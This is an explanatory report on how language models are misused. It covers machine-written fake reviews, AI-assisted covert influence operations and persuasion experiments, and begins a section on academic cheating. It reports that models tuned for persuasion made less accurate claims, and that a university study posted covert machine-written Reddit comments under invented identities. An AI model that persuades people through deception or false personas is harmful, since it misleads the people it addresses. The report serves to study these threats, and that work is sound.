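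After ChatGPT's release, the share of Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT flagged as machine-written rose to about 3.5% in March 2023 and fell back to about 2.3% by July. On Amazon it rose to about 6%. Correcting for false positives lowers the estimates to about 1% for Yelp in July and 3% for Amazon, assuming ZeroGPT caught every machine-written review. If it caught only half, the true shares would be about twice as high.

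Knight and colleagues chose a technology-minded city and a category of gadgets because they expected more people to use ChatGPT there, so the share of machine-written reviews may have been lower in general at the time. But their data end when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so they don't show how the share has changed since.

More recently, the detector company Pangram checked 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling Amazon products. Its detector flagged 909 of them (3%) as AI-generated with high confidence (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*).

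Spero, Pangram's chief executive, does not give a false-positive rate. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of human-written Amazon reviews of under 50 words. If the reviews in Spero's sample were all that short, mistakes could explain nearly all of the flags. On the longer passages in the test, Pangram's false-positive rate was at most 0.8%, which would mean that more than 2% of Spero's sample was machine-written. Front-page reviews are probably longer than average, so most of the 909 flags are likely to be correct.

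They still do not reveal the share across all of Amazon, because the front page is not a random sample. Spero told a reporter that some machine-written reviews had risen to the top of Amazon's results because they were so detailed, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

The largest count, from December 2024, covers 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. The Transparency Company, a technology firm and watchdog that uses software to find fake reviews, judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake. The company was also highly confident that 2.3 million of the 73 million, or about 3%, were partly or entirely machine-written, ABC News reports. It is unclear how many reviews fall into both groups. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million likely fakes. Models may also have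 written some of the other likely fakes, but the company was not confident enough to count them.

| Study | Reviews | Detector | False-positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues, Yelp | 79,233 restaurant reviews, January 2022 to August 2023 | ZeroGPT | About 1.5% | About 2.3% in July 2023 |
| Knight and colleagues, Amazon | 124,513 camera reviews, mostly 2018 to 2023 | ZeroGPT | About 3% | About 6% in 2023 |
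| Spero | 30,000 front-page Amazon reviews, published July 2025 | Pangram | Not reported | 3% |
| Transparency Company | 73 million service reviews, published December 2024 | Its own software | Not reported | About 3% |

Pangram benefits when machine-written reviews look common, and the Transparency Company may too. But their figures are close to the corrected Amazon estimate by Knight and colleagues, who are academics. The similarity is partly luck, since the samples come from different years and different kinds of business.

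Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for machine-written reviews on Trustpilot without using a text detector. They started with 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 and chose ten dates when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. For the week before and the week after each date, they compared reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones. They expected a better or cheaper model to change the unverified reviews more, because they reasoned that people who generate reviews with a model would mostly post unverified ones.

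Unverified reviews became slightly more negative. Relative to verified reviews, their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points and their share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. New models drove the effect, rather than price cuts. It is plausible that price cuts made no difference, since generating a review of average length with OpenAI's models already cost well under a tenth of a cent in early 2023.

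Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using the new models to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing self-praise, and that their method cannot show how many reviews are machine-written. Their results could also be explained by unhappy customers using the new models to write genuine complaints. The number of reviews, their length and their similarity to one another did not change significantly, though a flood of generated text might have affected all three. The researchers did find a brief rise in the number of days on which a single company received 20 or more unverified reviews. The study therefore suggests manipulation, but it is weaker evidence than a case in which investigators identify the fakes.

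### How many of the machine-written reviews are fake

Becky Foley, head of trust and safety at Tripadvisor, says in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* that most machine-written reviews are not fake. She says most come from ordinary travellers who want more polished prose. Her opinion carries more weight than a guess based on the text alone because Tripadvisor can see how people use their accounts, but she gives no percentage.

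Pangram's data can't show how many machine-written reviews are fake. Of the Amazon reviews it flagged, 93% carried the "Verified Purchase" badge, meaning that the reviewer bought the product. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust, but most of these reviewers could just as well have been real customers who used a chatbot. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of human-written reviews that had the badge.

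Star ratings are a slightly better clue. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human-written ones. If honest customers who use a model gave the same ratings as everyone else, and every fake gave five stars, fakes would have to make up about 37% of the flagged reviews to explain the extra five-star ratings, or about 55% to explain the shortage of one-star ratings. But there may be far fewer fakes than that, because satisfied customers may be more likely than angry ones to ask a chatbot for help.

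In Knight and colleagues' samples, by contrast, the flagged reviews had much the same spread of ratings as the rest. However, at least half of the flagged reviews were probably written by people, and those would naturally have ratings like the rest.

Spero told ABC News that many machine-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough reviews to earn an "Elite" badge, which brings invitations to events. These people may have eaten at some of the restaurants they reviewed and made up visits to others.

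The clearest documented case of machine-written fake reviews involves malicious apps. *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that in 2024 DoubleVerify, which sells fraud detection to advertisers and publishers, found tens of thousands of such reviews promoting thousands of apps in phone and television app stores.

Its researchers had separate evidence of machine authorship and of fraud. Some reviews contained the phrase "I am a language model", and others repeated the same expressions. The apps typically installed malware or required intrusive permissions. Some faked background audio playback so that their makers could charge advertisers for nonexistent listeners. One warning sign was a set of ratings with about 90% five-star reviews, 10% one-star reviews and nothing in between.

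The leftover chatbot phrase is convincing evidence that a machine wrote the reviews containing it. Repeated expressions are weaker evidence, since a human fraudster who copies and pastes would also leave them. DoubleVerify found more than three times as many apps with such reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. This can't be turned into a rate without the total number of apps it examined in each period.

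### Why removal totals do not answer the question

Platforms publish much larger numbers than any of these studies do. Google's figures for 2025 come from Samantaray's *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (2026), Amazon's come from the company itself, and Trustpilot's come from Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Tripadvisor (2025) reports every two years, so its latest figures are for 2024.

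| Platform | Year | Reviews blocked or removed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 292 million that broke its rules | Over 1 billion published |
| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | Over 275 million suspected fakes blocked in 2024 |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million fakes | 11% of submissions |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million fakes | About 9% of 31.1 million submissions |

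None of these totals separates machine-written fakes from the rest, and Google's also includes reviews that broke its other rules. Platforms also catch many fakes from the way accounts behave. Amazon says the signals it uses include links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Foley told CNBC that Tripadvisor's system increasingly relies more on how people post a review than on its text. If a hundred reviews of one hotel arrive from the same disguised internet address, the company can reject them all without running a text detector.

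Definitions of a fake review also vary. Tripadvisor counts biased reviews as fake, such as those that hotel staff solicit from relatives to win a bonus, and it removed 360,000 reviews linked to employee incentive schemes.

Growth in these totals is no better evidence of AI use than the totals themselves. Trustpilot's removals rose from 4.5 million in 2024 to 7.8 million in 2025, and the company warned that "bad actors" were using AI to deceive people on a larger scale, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Tripadvisor's total more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but Foley said this did not mean the number of fakes on the site had doubled. She attributed the increase to better detection, a stricter policy on rewards for reviews, and more submissions.

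Totals also leave out the fakes that a platform misses. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after findings about whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Business Quarter reports that Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

Two platforms count machine-written reviews. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, or about 0.7% of submissions, and Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected ones in 2025. But Tripadvisor bans all machine-written reviews, and Yelp requires people to write their own, so both figures include reviews by honest customers. Amazon and Trustpilot allow customers to use AI if the review reflects a genuine experience.

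The machine-written share of Tripadvisor's fake reviews can't be found by dividing its 214,000 reviews by its 2.7 million fakes, which would give 8%. Most of the 214,000 were honest if Foley is right, and models may have written many of the 2.7 million without anyone checking for it.

### Can readers tell?

Readers cannot recognise a carefully made machine-written review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 British adults 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and 25 written by ChatGPT. The participants classified 50.8% correctly, about the same as chance. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to mistake negative fakes for real reviews, which would help anyone trying to attack a competitor.

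The test used unusually good forgeries. The researchers studied thousands of real reviews, then instructed the model to vary its length and tone and to make occasional spelling mistakes. A seller in a hurry might take less care. The 25 "real" reviews came from Amazon's public pages, so some of them may also have been fakes, written by people. The experiment therefore tested whether people recognise machine writing rather than dishonesty.

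Meng and colleagues also asked several language models to judge the reviews. The models did no better than people, partly because they tended to label most reviews as real. Purpose-built detectors such as Pangram do far better.

A detector's results on its developer's own test data can be misleading. For *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) generated 78,000 reviews with six models and trained a detector on them. The detector was almost perfect on reviews from the same collection but did worse on an outside benchmark that included film reviews and Reddit posts.

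Shoppers were already bad at spotting fake reviews written by people. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes a study by Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li in which participants tried to identify products with bought reviews. Reading the reviews did not improve their accuracy. If readers can't recognise a human-written fake from its wording, a model that writes more convincingly gives a fraudster little extra advantage over them.

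### What machine writing does to a review's helpfulness

Knight and colleagues found that readers on both Yelp and Amazon gave fewer votes to reviews that ZeroGPT flagged. After the researchers adjusted for length, star rating and other features, a flagged Yelp review from the ChatGPT period had about 0.9 fewer "useful" votes than an unflagged one (the average was 1.3). On Amazon, the gap was about 4.6 "helpful" votes (the average was 6.5). These gaps look large next to the averages because a few reviews collect very many votes.

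Part of the gap could have arisen because newer reviews had less time to collect votes, or because worse reviewers were more likely to use ChatGPT. To rule out these explanations, the researchers compared the same reviewers before and after ChatGPT's release. On Yelp, reviewers whose reviews ZeroGPT flagged more often after the release received fewer votes, but only if they lacked an Elite badge. The Amazon sample was too small for a clear result.

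An experiment with 292 people suggests that readers' ratings of a review depend more on whether they think AI wrote it than on the text itself. Knight and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 25 Yelp reviews, then told participants that what they were reading was written by either a customer or ChatGPT. When participants believed a customer had written a review, they rated the machine-written versions as highly as the originals. When they believed it was ChatGPT, they rated authenticity about 1.8 to 2.5 points lower on a seven-point scale, even if a person had written the review.

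In a second experiment, with 587 people, most of this penalty disappeared when participants also learned that the review came from a "verified in-person experience". Readers seem to dislike machine-written reviews mainly because they suspect that nobody visited the restaurant. The result is somewhat weaker than it looks because the main analysis, as planned in advance, excluded people who did not believe the verification, and they were the most likely to remain suspicious.

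### How fake reviews affect sales

There is good evidence that fake reviews cause harm, but it is not specific to language models. Gandhi and colleagues identified 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers sought fake reviews in private Facebook groups, then tracked the weekly ratings, prices, advertising and sales ranks of these products and their close competitors.

UCLA Anderson Review reports that the cheating sellers sold 27.2% more units on average, even though they raised their prices. Honest competitors sold 4.4% fewer units and cut their prices in response. Shoppers gained from the price cuts, but they lost at least as much by buying worse products.

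Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) describes research at George Mason University suggesting that fake praise can also damage a business's reputation and reduce customers' trust in it. A seller could plausibly gain sales at first and lose that trust later.

Language models would add to these harms if they led to more fake reviews or more effective ones, but no one has reliably measured either effect. Sellers were still recruiting people to write reviews in October 2026, when *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) described a market on Facebook and specialised websites where people get free products or commissions for five-star reviews. A free product usually costs the seller far more than the writing, with or without a model. Models could save more money where reviewers don't need to buy anything, as with free apps.

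### The American rule and the Rytr case

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews in a rule that took effect in October 2024. Penalties can reach almost $52,000 per violation. ABC News notes that the websites hosting the reviews are exempt, because American law does not hold them liable for what others post. Since April 2025, British law has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes.

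The US rule targets fake reviews, so a customer who has a chatbot describe a real purchase honestly is not breaking it. Spero writes that leaving a machine-written review is illegal in the United States, and Lazzaro also describes the rule as a ban on machine-written reviews. Both confuse machine-written reviews with fake ones, which the table at the start of the section separates.

In September 2024 the FTC also took action against the company behind Rytr, a writing tool that could generate reviews. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated reviews in very large numbers, at least in the hundreds and possibly in the thousands. The businesses reviewed included firms that fix garage doors and dealers in copies of designer handbags. Even if true, this would show only what subscribers generated, not how many reviews they posted or whether anyone believed them. The FTC finalised a settlement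 with Rytr in December 2024 and set it aside a year later.

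## What have language models added to disinformation campaigns?

Language models have let propagandists write more, and in more languages, but there is little evidence that they have helped propaganda reach or persuade more people. The best before-and-after study found that a Russian-linked news site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted a model, while the articles stayed about as persuasive. The operation that spread furthest among those OpenAI has exposed used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for its own bosses. In experiments, chatbots now change people's minds more than champion debaters do, but their lead depends on long conversations that few targets of propaganda have.

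### The parts of an operation

A covert influence operation needs content, a way to distribute it, an audience that pays attention, and accounts or organisations that hide who is behind the operation. All this used to take many people. Around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian propaganda company, published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. The team used 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

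A language model can do most of the writing in a disinformation campaign. It can also translate, invent biographies for fake people, draft emails to editors and write code that logs in to many accounts. It cannot give a new account real followers. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation but not with their main challenge, distribution.

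### How OpenAI rates reach

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) proposed. An operation moves up the scale when its message "breaks out" of the community where the operators planted it. The examples in the table all come from Nimmo's paper, which predates ChatGPT, so none of them involved it.

| Category | How far the message spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
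| Two | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out | A pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Breaks out on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Reaches mainstream media | A false story from a fake Iranian website that Reuters briefly reported |
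| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | WikiLeaks offering to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic Party |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair after the emails came out |

A category describes how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. Nimmo argues that investigators cannot practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, but they can track its content from one community to the next. Content has to reach a community before it can change minds there.

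Nimmo gives an example of how first impressions of a campaign can be wrong. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies in Houston from thousands of miles away. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt, but investigators, including Nimmo, at first assumed that the operation had succeeded.

A high rating can also rest on a single event. If people ignore a thousand of a campaign's posts and a senator repeats one, the campaign belongs in Category Five, even if the senator's audience is unimpressed. Low ratings can mislead too. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that the scale works better for operations meant to go viral than for others. A forged memo that fooled ten officials could do a lot of damage and still be rated Category One.

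### Four operations from 2026

OpenAI described these four operations in reports published between June and October 2026.

| Operation | What ChatGPT did | Other parts of the operation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon", from China | Comments, comics and edited images about electricity prices; work reports; code for handling accounts | Fake accounts on X, links to real news stories | No meaningful breakout |
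| International Burke Institute, from Russia | Posts promoting the institute; posts and logos for Telegram channels | A website filled largely with copied articles | Lower end of Category Three |
| "Dark Clark", from Russia | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents and audio scripts | Paid researchers, impersonated officials, stories in the press | Category Five |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Polished articles, pitches to editors, batches of comments | Seven fake journalists, about a dozen real outlets | Category Four for articles, Two for comments |

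The Chinese campaign came closest to what forecasters feared in 2019, because a model wrote the propaganda itself. The operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They prompted the model in Chinese for English comments by supposed Americans, arguing that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They drew on a regional newspaper's reporting and posted the comments next to links to genuine news, so the deception was mainly about who wrote the comments.

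OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion. It put a related campaign about tariffs in Category One, and most of the posts it found from the tariff campaign had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in associating opposition to them with China. But it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had, and it did not exaggerate their success.

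The second operation promoted an invented "expert community", the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the advertising, but the supposed research came from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One piece on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

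The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI's models had not produced the site's articles or its country reports, and some of the text seemed to be a machine translation from a Slavic language. One article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

Posts about the institute typically got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators used ChatGPT to write German posts for one of these channels, so some of its text may have reached a real audience, although follower counts can include fake accounts.

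### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two further campaigns. The Russian one, Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They paid real researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

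In May 2026, according to their own reports, Dark Clark's operators posed as the education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, the Polish press took up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. OpenAI considers Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation it has found because it drew this response from a politician, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

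Other stories led to fact-checks and official denials. During protests in Bolivia, the group circulated a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz, which the government denied. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings and to forge leaked documents. But most of their AI use was for things other than fake material.

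The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, relied on a model for more of its core work. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to draft the emails pitching them to editors. From July 2025 to October 2026, roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles under seven invented names. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. One fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and publish without an editor's approval.

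### How much of the reach belongs to the model?

Dark Clark's Category Five rating applies to the whole operation, but for most of the operation's activities, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Lima story spread because teachers obeyed a forged instruction, journalists found the result newsworthy, and a politician saw a chance to comment. The only writing this certainly required from the operators was a convincing email. Without ChatGPT, they would have spent longer on paperwork for their superiors, but the story could have spread just as far.

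The rating is therefore very weak evidence that AI makes propaganda more effective. To credit a model with some of a campaign's reach, an investigator would need to show that the campaign depended on the model's work and that the operators could not easily have done that work another way. OpenAI says that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

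Campaign material that OpenAI did not see may still have been written by a language model, because the operators could have used another company's model or one on their own computers. Lautman reports that in July 2026 a separate investigation found that Politology, a Russian influence network with possible links to Dark Clark, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody has established that Dark Clark's operators used those accounts.

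Some of the record of what Dark Clark achieved also comes from the operators themselves. OpenAI confirmed that the press articles existed, but warned that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Bogus Bylines is better evidence that language models made a real contribution. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. This is plausible for long articles in polished English. But the fake Iranian story that Reuters picked up also reached Category Four, without a language model, so language models may have increased the number of articles placed rather than how far any of them spread.

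The operators of the Iranian campaign also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies and were rated Category Two. The campaign's articles were rated Category Four because real outlets with their own readers published them. The operators used ChatGPT for both, so its use cannot explain the difference in ratings.

Using a commercial model can also expose propagandists. Dark Clark's operators gave ChatGPT their internal reports, including salaries and staffing decisions, and OpenAI was able to read them. Linvill said the shortcut helped get them caught.

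OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny, and Johnson notes that few rated above Category One or Two. Like other counts of banned accounts, these figures don't measure how common the abuse is, and companies also choose which operations to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The most careful operators may not appear at all. OpenAI reports that one Chinese strategy for online operations favours Chinese models that can be downloaded and run locally.

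### A propaganda site before and after

Case reports rarely compare an operation before and after it began using AI. The exception is DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson exposed it as part of a Russian operation in December 2023, after the researchers had downloaded nearly everything on the site. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023.

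The site began using a language model on or around 20 September 2023. Before then, every story was copied from one of a few other websites, mostly the American hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a source, but the wording was new. One article published on 20 September included a notice that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Later articles contained other text left over from the model, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, as instructed.

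After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. Wack and colleagues used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have inflated the increase.

The effort saved on writing can't fully explain the growth, because the operators had been copying and pasting, which already took almost none. Leftover notes show that they also had the model score news stories for importance, so they may have automated the choice of what to publish. The operators may also have hired staff or received more money at the same time, which Wack and colleagues accept they cannot rule out.

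The model seems to have helped more with variety. A propagandist who copies articles can use only those that already have the right slant. With a model, DC Weekly could take stories from Fox News, or translate stories from Russian state media, and rewrite them in a tone hostile to NATO and the US government.

The site's coverage shifted toward guns, crime and international news between June and October. Wack and colleagues used a program that scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text matches a subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The site's new sources may simply have covered more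 crime than its old ones.

The researchers also measured diversity with entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of an article devoted to each of 28 topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site became broader, because this entropy only measures how much each article mixes topics. A site with 28 articles, each about a single, different topic, would score zero.

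To test persuasiveness, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Readers rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read an article from either period agreed with its main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings for the two periods differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

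With so few articles, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The site had stolen its older articles from professional partisan writers, so the model roughly matched the work of professionals. With the model, DC Weekly published more articles on a wider range of subjects, with little or no loss of persuasiveness per article.

The study could not measure how many people read the additional articles, and the site's greatest successes did not depend on them. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media and members of the US Congress repeated one of these, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. That is at least Category Five by Nimmo's definition. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news probably made the site look real when an invented story appeared on it.

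### How persuasive are language models?

Experiments can measure persuasion directly because researchers decide who sees what, and the simplest ones have people read a text. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote about the same claims. About 24% of Americans who had read nothing agreed with the claims, compared with about 44% of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47% of those who read the originals. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or picked the best results, GPT-3's articles were in some conditions as persuasive as the originals.

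Conversation lets a model answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. Supplying a lot of information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a serious concern with disinformation because the people running a campaign do not mind if its claims are false.

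These trials did not show whether a model could persuade people better than a skilled person could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

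The human persuaders had strong incentives to win. One group was made up of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The other was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written in their place.

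| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and length | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 points |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. In another of the experiments, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

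The AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Even then, it was as persuasive as some of the best-prepared human persuaders anyone has tested, and a campaign can run thousands of copies at once.

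### From a willing participant to a passing reader

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and spent about 15 minutes on one political question, while someone scrolling past a comment on X looks at it for perhaps a second or two. The campaign on data centres used comments too short to hold the many facts that gave the AI its lead over debaters. In the 2025 trials, a conversation was also roughly 40% to 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

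Suppose a campaign approaches 100,000 people with a chatbot, 1% of them have a full conversation, and those people shift by 13 points, as participants did in the experiment. If nobody else changes their mind, the average shift among the people approached is 0.13 points. That is a hundredth of the effect measured in the experiment, though it could still matter in a very close vote. The effect could also shrink if opponents use chatbots too, or as people forget the conversation.

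Reading experiments come closer to ordinary propaganda, but they have a similar limitation. Participants in the studies of GPT-3 and DC Weekly read an article because researchers gave it to them, whereas a real reader has to come across it, decide to open it and read past the headline.

Researchers from the University of Zurich came closer to field conditions by deceiving Reddit users. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 machine-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it, without telling the users or moderators. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from earlier posts.

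In this forum, users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, the machine-written comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. After the moderators revealed the test in April 2025 and many users protested, the researchers decided not to publish, so the result never went through peer review. The result suggests that a model can persuade people who don't know it is a model. But most deltas come from people who have asked strangers to change their minds, so they are far more receptive than most targets of propaganda. The comments also used false personal stories, and the test cannot show how much of their success came from those stories rather than their arguments.

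Covert operations may be moving towards conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and influence operators already use AI to hold conversations with voters. None of the four operations above depended on long private conversations, so their low engagement is poor evidence of what such conversations could achieve.

### Counting AI in elections

Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators widely predicted widespread AI-generated deception. Afterwards, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in those elections, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged that half involved no intention to deceive. Some campaigns, for instance, openly used AI to translate a candidate's speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that propagandists could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without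 AI, such as by editing a video or giving it a false caption.

Meta similarly reported that, during the major elections of 2024, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation on its platforms that its fact-checking partners rated. The two findings support the view that AI mattered little that year. Easily made fakes have always been available, and people who want to believe a false story do not need a more sophisticated one.

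One objection to such counts is that they miss almost all machine-written text. Reporters and fact-checkers notice a faked video of a candidate because someone can show that the event never happened, but a machine-written comment calling the candidate dishonest contains nothing to debunk, and readers cannot tell that a model wrote it. *WIRED*'s collection consists largely of images, audio and video, and Meta's percentage covers only items that a fact-checker chose to examine. A database of incidents would record DC Weekly as a single case, although the site published thousands of machine-written articles in ten weeks.

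The criticism is right that machine-written text is undercounted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. But this does not show that the uncounted text changed any votes. The machine-written comments that OpenAI has traced mostly went unread, and DC Weekly's rewritten articles were no more persuasive than its earlier copied ones.

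Running a good detector on a random sample of political posts would estimate the share written by machines, but not the share that is deceptive. To find covert operations, a platform would have to combine the sample with account data, such as where the owners log in and whether they coordinate their posts. To estimate the effect on voters, it would also need to know who saw the posts.

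## How much academic cheating is done with language models?

In a December 2025 poll of British undergraduates, 94% said they had used AI to help with assessed work, and 12% said they had put AI-written text directly into it. British universities confirmed about 5 cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in the 2023–24 academic year. Confirmed cases are much rarer than AI use partly because some cheating goes undetected, and partly because most students who use AI for coursework are not cheating.

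### When using a model is cheating

Using a language model for academic work is cheating if the rules forbid it, or if the writer hides it when the rules require disclosure, so the same use may be allowed in one course but not another. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a case summary from the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a university that asked students to declare any use of AI in their dissertations. One student used AI but left it off the form, then admitted it in an oral examination on their work. The university gave the dissertation zero, and the ombudsman rejected the student's complaint.

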